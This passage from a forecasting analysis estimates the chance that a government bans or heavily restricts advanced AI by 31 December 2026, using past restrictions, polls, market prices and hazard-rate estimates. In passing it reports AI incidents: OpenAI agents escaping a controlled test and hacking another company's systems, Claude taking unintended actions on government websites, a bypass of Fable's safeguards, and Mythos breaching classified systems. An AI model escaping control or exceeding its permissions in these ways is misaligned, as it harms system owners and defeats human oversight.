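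The political row of the table matters most for a 2026 forecast. Barnett classifies company influence as reversible, and the midterms support this, since voters rejected many of the industry's candidates in a single day. Dependence on AI is harder to undo because it grows as more hospitals, offices and army units build AI into their work.

### When large industries lost anyway

Governments have sometimes restricted an industry despite the money at stake. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany took its seven oldest nuclear reactors offline. It later agreed to pay the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. Germany still needed electricity from its newer reactors, which delayed its nuclear phase-out but did not prevent it.

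China outlawed cryptocurrency mining in 2021, when it had more Bitcoin mining than any other country. This is a counterexample to the pattern that bans come from countries without the industry. But the comparison with AI is limited, because all the world's cryptocurrency is worth roughly what companies in the S&P 500 lost on 5 November, and armies were not using it to choose targets, as some do with AI.

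In the United States, pressure against restricting AI is most effective in Congress, where the industry's allies can block a bill. Trump can also veto any bill that passes. A disaster on the scale of Fukushima might overcome that opposition, but in ordinary times money and lobbying are enough to stop a ban.

Opponents of restriction have much less power to prevent an executive order, because officials can issue one before anyone has time to lobby against it. But they can get an order lifted sooner, and worry about investors' confidence may have helped to end the June order after 18 days. Military users are more likely to win exemptions for themselves than to keep a product available to everyone else.

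A small country without a frontier developer faces few of these pressures. Its ban would not move share prices, and the American networks do not fund its politicians. The ban would mostly hurt its own firms and public services, which would lose tools that foreign competitors could still use.

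## Signals that come before a restriction, and where they stand

Money and lobbying change little in a few weeks, so a new restriction in December 2026 would need a trigger. In earlier cases, six kinds of signal came first: a named incident, a complaint by a credible insider, an official finding, a shift in public opinion, an existing legal power and industry consent. Governments acted within days only when they were worried about a product already in use and had a law they could apply. On 6 December they had such laws, but no new incident that would raise such a worry was publicly known.

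### Lead times and false alarms

| Signal | Restriction followed (time taken) | No restriction so far |
|---|---|---|
| Named incident | ChatGPT data breach, 2023 (10 days); bypass of Fable's safeguards, 2026 (3 days at most) | Escape of OpenAI agents, July 2026; Claude's unintended actions, October 2026 |
| Insider complaint | Biologists' appeal of 1974 (about 2 years, to official guidelines) | Resignations at OpenAI, 2024, and Anthropic, 2026 |
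| Official finding | US intelligence on the firm Megaspeed, 2026 (25 days from the press report) | US concern about AI and encryption, 2026 |
| Shift in public opinion | Texas pause on data centre permits, 2026 (under a year) | Majorities for slowing AI, since 2025 at the latest |
| Existing legal power | Privacy law against ChatGPT; export law against Fable | EU power to withdraw models, since August 2026 |
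| Industry consent | OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, 2026 (days, voluntary) | OpenAI leaders' call for oversight, 2023 |

The right-hand column is certainly too short, because a warning that comes to nothing leaves less of a record than a ban.

Incidents are the signal with the shortest lead time before a restriction, provided that officials can take something offline. ChatGPT and Fable were available to the public, so shutting them down ended the danger that officials saw. The OpenAI agents that escaped from a controlled test in July hacked into another company's systems, and neither company noticed at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. By the time the public heard about it, governments had no obvious product to withdraw.

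Without a suitable law, restrictions take longer, even after a disaster. Italians voted against nuclear power about 18 months after Chernobyl, and Congress took six weeks to pass the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks. An existing legal power is therefore more a condition that makes the other signals matter than a signal itself.

Officials can leave a finding unused until it becomes public. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for suspected chip smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 29 October 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, 25 days after that report.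 The case concerned chips, but an agency embarrassed by publicity could act just as fast against an AI model.

Official alarm about Anthropic's Mythos had a weaker effect at first. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, believes this led to President Trump's executive order of 2 June. That order came eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and its reviews were voluntary. The binding export order came only after Fable went on public sale.

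Warnings from insiders have been the least reliable signal of a coming restriction. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes how the company had to defend itself, but no government restricted its models.

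In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reported that several researchers publicly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but called the risk from present models low. An official would struggle to base an emergency order on that assessment, because such an order needs a specific product and a present danger.

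Public appeals have done no better. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Todayville's *Despite global pressure, Americans want the tech industry to slow down* notes that the pause never happened. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT the same month, but over privacy rather than because of the letter. In autumn 2025, scientists and political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who want binding limits. No country is known to have enacted a prohibition since.

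Companies can easily agree to restrictions on products that don't exist yet. When OpenAI's leaders called for oversight of superintelligence in 2023, they warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The strict rules they wanted for future systems would not have affected the models they were selling.

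### Incidents since July

By 10 September, CBS News was describing a hacking incident at Anthropic as the fourth of its kind. On 9 October, Anthropic published an investigation into unintended actions that Claude had taken during evaluations and internal use on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

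These incidents gave Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar arguments for their bill and led to the EU inquiries, but no government is known to have restricted a model because of them. Another incident of the same size would therefore probably not lead to a restriction in December. A much worse one might, and officials could then cite the earlier incidents as evidence that the companies had been warned.

In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. Lau and colleagues report that it will act as a rapid-response group, using its members' contacts to find out what caused an AI failure and inform Congress. This could lead to earlier hearings, but a caucus cannot order a company to do anything.

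A leap in capability has not been enough to bring a restriction either. On 3 September OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders announced his bill the same day, but no government is known to have taken Astra off the market.

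### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but far fewer choose a ban when a pollster also offers strict rules. The table compares four polls from 2026. The AP-NORC results come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and the answer options come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Straits Times reported the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Common Dreams reported the Data for Progress poll. The fourth poll comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

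| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Data for Progress, published 9 September | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
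| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |

The 68% and the 21% are compatible. Data for Progress asked about a single proposal, which a voter who wants Congress to do something about AI will tend to support. The AI Policy Institute made people choose between options, and most preferred rules.

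An earlier survey has the same overlap. In Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both, although development cannot continue slowly while it is paused. In the newest poll on superintelligence, published four days before the midterms, over half of voters opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

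The wording matters as much for questions about danger. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll covered by The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, yet 50% said it was good for them personally. A ban on existing chatbots would therefore take away something many people value, which may be why a pause on new models is easier to support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

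It is also unclear whether opinion shifted much in 2026. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). That is close to the 64% in September, after a summer of incidents. The comparison is imperfect because 16% told Pew they were not sure, and 75% of those who gave an opinion said "too quickly". Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who think AI harms society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but the margin of error was three points.

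The midterms showed that voters care about data centres, but not that they want a ban on AI models. In the NBC exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin). *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) treats the local votes against data centres as separate from views on AI research. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) suggests the two may be linked, since voters who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. But it adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue.

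An approaching election can push politicians to act on public opinion. In 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but he paused data centre permits two months before he was up for election. Members of Congress have no election approaching in December 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,705 adults that ended on 9 November, nine in ten wanted the new Congress to focus on the cost of living in its first 100 days. Fewer chose AI regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Most Americans want new Democratic Congress to end Trump's Iran war*.

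### Trump, from "hoax" to guardrails

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". Later that month he met technology leaders at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord on super intelligence, which he called a "constitution", to police themselves. In early November Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

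Trump had political reasons to soften his position on AI. Only 31% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll approved of his handling of it, and his party then lost both chambers of Congress. But 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so Democrats had not won broad trust on the issue either.

The president's statements have been a poor guide to his administration's actions. It took two Anthropic models offline in June, three months before he called the danger a hoax, and has issued no similar public order since he accepted guardrails. His November remarks make it easier for officials to defend a restriction as his policy, but they do not suggest that he has one in mind. The guardrails he has accepted at home so far are mostly promises by companies.

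### Companies that slow themselves down

On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next leading model in January at the earliest, at least six weeks later than planned. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continue. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

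Amodei also proposed five principles for a federal law. Government agencies or licensed independent testers would examine models and could block their training or release. This appears to go further than Anthropic's October draft, which left that decision to a court. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Even if Congress enacted all five principles, the result would be licensing, which by itself satisfies neither forecasting question.

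Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, at a "real competitive cost".

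OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Legislators also could not simply copy the proposal into a statute, because it doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

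This restraint may make a law more likely, because a company that has already slowed down loses less if the law makes its rivals do the same. OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and a law with inspections would largely solve that problem. Amodei explicitly asks for one, arguing that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. According to thezvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws.

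Alternatively, restraint may remove the need for a law, at least for politicians who never wanted one. Trump already uses the September accord this way, and OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies and gives governments no specific role. The events of June also support this reading. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 and received no order, while Anthropic received one after it declined, by the government's account, to pause Fable.

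Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that Anthropic's delay is much of a sacrifice. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus of 26 October, its existing products stayed on sale, and outsiders cannot check when it planned to start training or when it will. The criticism is fair, but the author accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The difficulty of checking is also an argument for Amodei's law, which would place independent evaluators inside each company.

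For the rest of 2026, the companies' restraint is more likely to replace a binding measure than to lead to one. Anthropic is also holding back some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improve, which leaves fewer new products that could alarm officials this month. Over a year or two, the companies' requests for common rules could well help a law pass. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. A Republican may find it easier to support a rule that Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted. That rule would probably require testing, since neither company has proposed stopping development.

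### The signals on 6 December 2026

| Signal | Present state | Usual lead time | Binding measure within 25 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named incident | Several since July, none known to require a product's withdrawal now | Days with an existing power; otherwise weeks to years | Yes, after a serious new incident |
| Insider complaint | Strong since September, but mostly about future models | No reliable lead time | Only if it reveals a present danger |
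| Official finding | EU still assessing; US officials worried about encryption | Days to weeks once public or urgent | Possible, by executive or regulatory order |
| Public opinion | Majority for slowing AI; little clear change since February | About a year or more | No |
| Leaders' statements | Trump accepts some guardrails but opposes "robust regulation" | No reliable lead time | Not on their own |
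| Existing legal power | Available in the US, the EU and many other countries | Shortens the response to days | Yes, but only with a trigger |
| Industry consent | Companies want common rules but disagree on the role of law | Days for a voluntary limit; years for a law | Unlikely; voluntary limits more likely |

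## How the cases score, and the chance for the remaining weeks

No country is known to have enacted a law that bans advanced AI, so the enacted-law question will almost certainly resolve no. The restriction question is less clear, because the US order of June 2026 meets some of its criteria. In the 25 days after 6 December, there is about a 0.2% chance that a government enacts a law banning advanced AI and a little under a 1% chance that one imposes a new heavy restriction.

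### The cases side by side

| Case | Instrument | Trigger | Scope | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Order under privacy law | Data breach | One chatbot, all of Italy | About 4 weeks | OpenAI met the regulator's demands |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Order under privacy law | Company denied that EU law applied to it | One chatbot, all of Italy | No end date | Not known to have ended |
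| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Regulator's recommendation | Privacy concerns | New downloads only | About 10 weeks | DeepSeek revised its privacy policy |
| Grok, three Southeast Asian countries, 2026 | Orders to block the service | Sexualised images | One chatbot in each country | Up to 3 weeks | X promised improvements |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Export-licence letter | Reported bypass of safeguards | On paper foreigners, in practice everyone | 18 days | Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic made commitments |
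| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 | Informal request | Government preview of the model | About 20 approved partners | 13 days | Officials agreed to a public launch |

None of these governments needed a new law, and each measure targeted a single company. Except for Italy's DeepSeek order, the measures all ended within about ten weeks, once the company had offered something in return. Users could always switch to another chatbot.

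The United States restrained its own leading developers over what their models could do, whereas Italy, South Korea and the Southeast Asian governments acted against foreign companies over privacy or images. The June order also began with a warning from inside the industry. According to Masnick (2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reported the weakness in Fable.

### Scoring the cases

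None of the six cases meets the first requirement of the enacted-law question, because no legislature passed anything. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, based the June order on a 2018 statute and existing regulations, neither of which explicitly bans advanced AI. He also demanded a licence, but the question doesn't count licensing requirements.

Under the restriction question, South Korea's recommendation and the request about GPT-5.6 don't count because the companies could legally have refused. The blocks in Italy and Southeast Asia were binding, but they probably don't count either, because if blocking one chatbot were enough, the question would have been settled before betting opened. According to the question's background section, ChatGPT was already restricted in "over two dozen countries" in 2025 and China regulates generative AI, yet Manifold still listed the question as open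 in May 2026.

The June order is the only serious candidate.

| Criterion in the restriction question | Reason to count the June order | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Official announcement or legislation | Lutnick's letter was binding, and an official later defended it in Congress | Commerce sent the letter privately |
| Prevents widespread commercial use | For two weeks no customer could use either model | Older Claude models and all rival models stayed on sale |
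| Systems "substantially modified or disabled" | Anthropic disabled both models and gave Fable a new filter | The letter left Americans free to use them |
| Restrictions on "imports, exports, or access to AI chips" do not count | The sentence appears to be about chips | Read strictly, it covers every export measure |
| "Unusually restrictive stance" | Customers worldwide lost two of the most capable models | The order hit one company and lasted 18 days |

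The question also relies on major news outlets, and some commentators did describe the order as a ban. The Council on Foreign Relations called it the "Fable 5 ban", and Dominican Republic Post's *US orders Anthropic to disable AI models for all foreign nationals* (2026) uses the word "disable", which also appears in the question.

The order could fairly count as a yes under the formal criteria alone, since they set no minimum duration or number of models. Under the whole page, though, it more likely counts as a no, because the closing note requires that a government effectively prohibit advanced AI, and in June Americans could still open ChatGPT, Gemini or an older version of Claude. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that the question's writer counts the order, and no yes resolution is known in the five months since Fable returned.

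### How other wordings would treat the same order

Small differences in the questions' wording would change the result. One RAND Forecasting Initiative question, which closed this summer, covered new export controls on frontier models but required them to "apply broadly" and not be limited to one entity. The June order fell within the question's dates but would have failed that test. The Manifold question about a ban in a G7 country generally excludes temporary suspensions, so the order would not count because it was short.

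By contrast, an order like the one against Anthropic would count for the Manifold question about OpenAI and xAI, even if the government reversed it within 72 hours. The betting exchange Kalshi would accept a law that stops American companies from selling language models to foreigners, according to rules reproduced by Solflare. Lutnick ordered roughly that, but he did it by letter, and Kalshi requires a statute.

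### Near misses since July

Russia came closest to a national law against some advanced models. Its first law on large AI models, which took effect on 1 September, offers developers state support and possibly protected markets if they meet rules on Russian ownership, data storage and "traditional" values, according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026). But Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) reported in June that the final version would not require every information system to use Russian models. Foreign systems already working in sensitive areas could stay until 2032 if their data remained in Russia.

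The law contains no ban on foreign models and no penalties, according to the accounting site Klerk.ru. The government can reserve certain uses for Russian models, but the rules on which models qualify do not take effect until 1 March 2027. This is a sector restriction, and it would not count under either question.

In November, an Estonian ministry gave DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen chatbot "red" security ratings. ERR News' *Estonia warns public to avoid DeepSeek, Qwen and Botastico AI platforms* reports that state agencies may not use DeepSeek, while families and businesses got only a recommendation to stop.

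American courts could act before the end of the year. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported on 28 September that Florida's attorney general had asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. No ruling on that request is known. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) says that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children to serious risks. An injunction in Florida could have effects well beyond the state, because OpenAI trains the same models for all its customers. But it would be a state court's order against one company, not a statute, and would probably not be a national restriction.

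Companies have also withdrawn models themselves. OpenAI pulled what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, according to thezvi's *AI #188*. People lost a model they might have used, but no government is known to have ordered the withdrawal.

### What forecasters expected

The latest known prices for the two Manifold questions are seven months old, and both predate the June order. Other sites host related questions. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* collects probabilities without betting, for the blog Astral Codex Ten's yearly forecasting contest. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* is a play-money version of it. On Polymarket, people bet real money. BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* (2025) reproduces one of Polymarket's markets, and Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal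 AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) gives a later price.

The last column of the table converts each price into a chance for the final 25 days of 2026. If P is the price and D is the number of days that were left at the time of that price, the chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(25/D). This assumes a constant hazard rate and no qualifying event so far.

| Question | Source | Date in 2026 | Chance | Participants or volume | Same rate over 25 days |
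|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction question | Manifold | 9 May | 32% | 10 traders | 4.0% |
| Enacted-law question | Manifold | 9 May | 20% | 5 traders | 2.3% |
| US safety statute or executive order | Manifold | 9 May | 26% | 34 traders | 3.1% |
| US safety statute or executive order | Metaculus | 26 July | 21% | 820 forecasters | 3.7% |
| US safety bill | BetaPoly | 12 May | 27% | $98,100 | 3.3% |
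| US safety bill | Miller | 30 May | 13% | About $99,000 | 1.6% |
| Order against an OpenAI or xAI model | Manifold | 17 June | 40% | 5 traders | 6.3% |

Most of these markets are too thin to trust. Traders had bet only 746 units of play money on Manifold's restriction question and 132 on its enacted-law question. Manifold gives each new user 1,000 units, so a single newcomer could have moved either price a long way. On Polymarket, the price in the safety bill market halved between 12 and 30 May, although people traded only about $1,000 in that time.

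The May prices also came around the time of news, on 6 May, that the White House was considering an order requiring companies to prove new models safe before release. A bot that trades on Manifold's version of the Metaculus question using a language model's estimate wrote that the news had raised the price by about 12 percentage points. But compliance with President Trump's order of 2 June is voluntary, so much of the reason for those prices no longer applies.

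The Metaculus forecast deserves the most weight because 820 people contributed, but much weaker measures than a ban would satisfy its question, such as a rule making developers report accidents or test their most capable models. Polymarket's question about a safety bill could likewise resolve yes if the bill only required human oversight of AI systems. In February, 18 traders on Manifold's *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave a 26% chance that Congress would restrict models above a certain size or amount of computation by 3 January 2027. Congress has passed no such restriction, which would also fall short of a ban.

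Two prediction-market prices have little to do with a ban on models. Polymarket's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* was at 93% in mid-May, with $50,534 traded. The price was probably that high because a pause "anywhere in the United States" would count. The trades listed in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* were each worth less than $100. In October traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), but that would have been the company's own decision.

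A better comparison is a forecast from last December. With 26 days of 2025 left, forecasters on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance that the United States would enact a law substantively regulating AI before the new year. A ban is much harder to pass than a regulation, but a ban in any country would count for the enacted-law question.

### The hazard-rate calculation

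If an event has happened k times in T days at a constant rate, the chance of at least one more in the next 25 days is 1 − e^(−25k/T). No country has passed a national law banning advanced AI in the roughly four years (1,461 days) since ChatGPT's release, so k is zero and the formula gives 0%. That is too low, because four years without a ban do not prove that one is impossible.

The usual remedy is to add an imaginary event to the count. Adding one gives 1 − e^(−25/1461), or 1.7%, and adding half an event gives 0.9%. The first figure roughly corresponds to treating every rate as equally plausible at the start, and the second gives more weight to low rates. The record is also consistent with a higher figure. If the true rate were three laws every 48 months, there would still be a 5% chance of four years without one, and the chance of a law in the next 25 days would also be 5%.

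Older technologies give a similar range. E-cigarettes, cryptocurrency and nuclear power had each been in use for four years without a national ban, as AI has now. The first ban came about one year later for e-cigarettes, at most five years later for cryptocurrency and about 20 years later for nuclear power, which Austria banned by law in 1978. Three bans in a combined 26 years imply a 0.8% chance in 25 days. Leaving out nuclear power raises this to 2.3%. Both figures are probably too high, because the list includes only technologies that some country eventually banned.

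Metaculus' *Will any regulatory body ban the deployment of AI agents* (2025) offers another check. In October 2025, ten forecasters gave a 28% chance that a regulator would ban them in at least one country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, before 2030. Spread evenly over the period, that is 0.5% in 25 days. Their answers ranged from 5% to 80%, or 0.1% to 2.6% in 25 days, so the average carries little information.

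For heavy restrictions the result depends on which events count.

| Events counted | Number | Period | Chance of another in 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with half a notional event | 0.5 | 48 months | 0.9% |
| The June order | 1 | 48 months | 1.7% |
| The June order and three bursts of chatbot blocks | 4 | 48 months | 6.6% |
| The June order | 1 | 2026 only | 7.1% |
| The June order and the Grok blocks | 2 | 2026 only | 14% |

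The estimates range from 0.9% to 14% only because they use different reference classes. Using only 2026 exaggerates the rate if the period was chosen because it contains two events, though it makes sense to focus on that year if models have become more alarming and officials more willing to act. The four-year record understates the rate, since for most of that time no model could do what worried officials about Fable. The higher estimates should be lowered further because they are for events that probably wouldn't settle the restriction question.

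### Adjusting for the calendar and the signals

Bills usually spend months in a legislature, which a constant rate ignores. No national parliament is known to have a ban on advanced AI awaiting a final vote. The US bill has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming law this month. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that even in the next Congress, Democrats will be well short of the 67 senators and 290 House members needed to override a veto.

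A government that rules by decree, or a parliament after a catastrophe, could still act without warning. If one ban in ten came with less than 25 days' public notice, the starting range of 0.9–1.7% would fall to 0.1–0.2%. I think 0.2% is the safer estimate, because the one-in-ten share is a guess and the international press may have missed a law passed by a small country. That is about a tenth of the chance implied by the May price on Manifold.

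An executive order needs no such preparation. The United States and the EU already have powers they could use within days. But no serious new incident is publicly known, and Anthropic is already holding back some new models. Together, these facts suggest about a 3% chance of another order like the one in June, which is between the 1.7% from the full record and the 7.1% from 2026 alone.

The chance of a new heavy restriction is then roughly the sum of three possibilities. The percentages are judgements informed by the rates above.

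| Event by 31 December | Chance that it happens | Chance that it counts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another order against one company's leading models | 3% | 20% | 0.6% |
| A national block on one chatbot | 4% | 2% | 0.1% |
| An order covering several leading developers | 0.2% | 80% | 0.2% |

A repeat of the June order would be more likely to count than the original, because it would probably still be in force at the deadline. The chances of the three possibilities add up to a little under 1%.

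The June order adds much more to the chance of a yes than the possibility of a new restriction does. If there is a 10% chance that the question's writer counts the order, the overall chance of a yes on the restriction question is about 11%. If that 10% were 2% instead, the overall chance would be about 3%, and if it were 25%, about 26%. Doubling the chance of a new restriction would raise the total by less than one percentage point.
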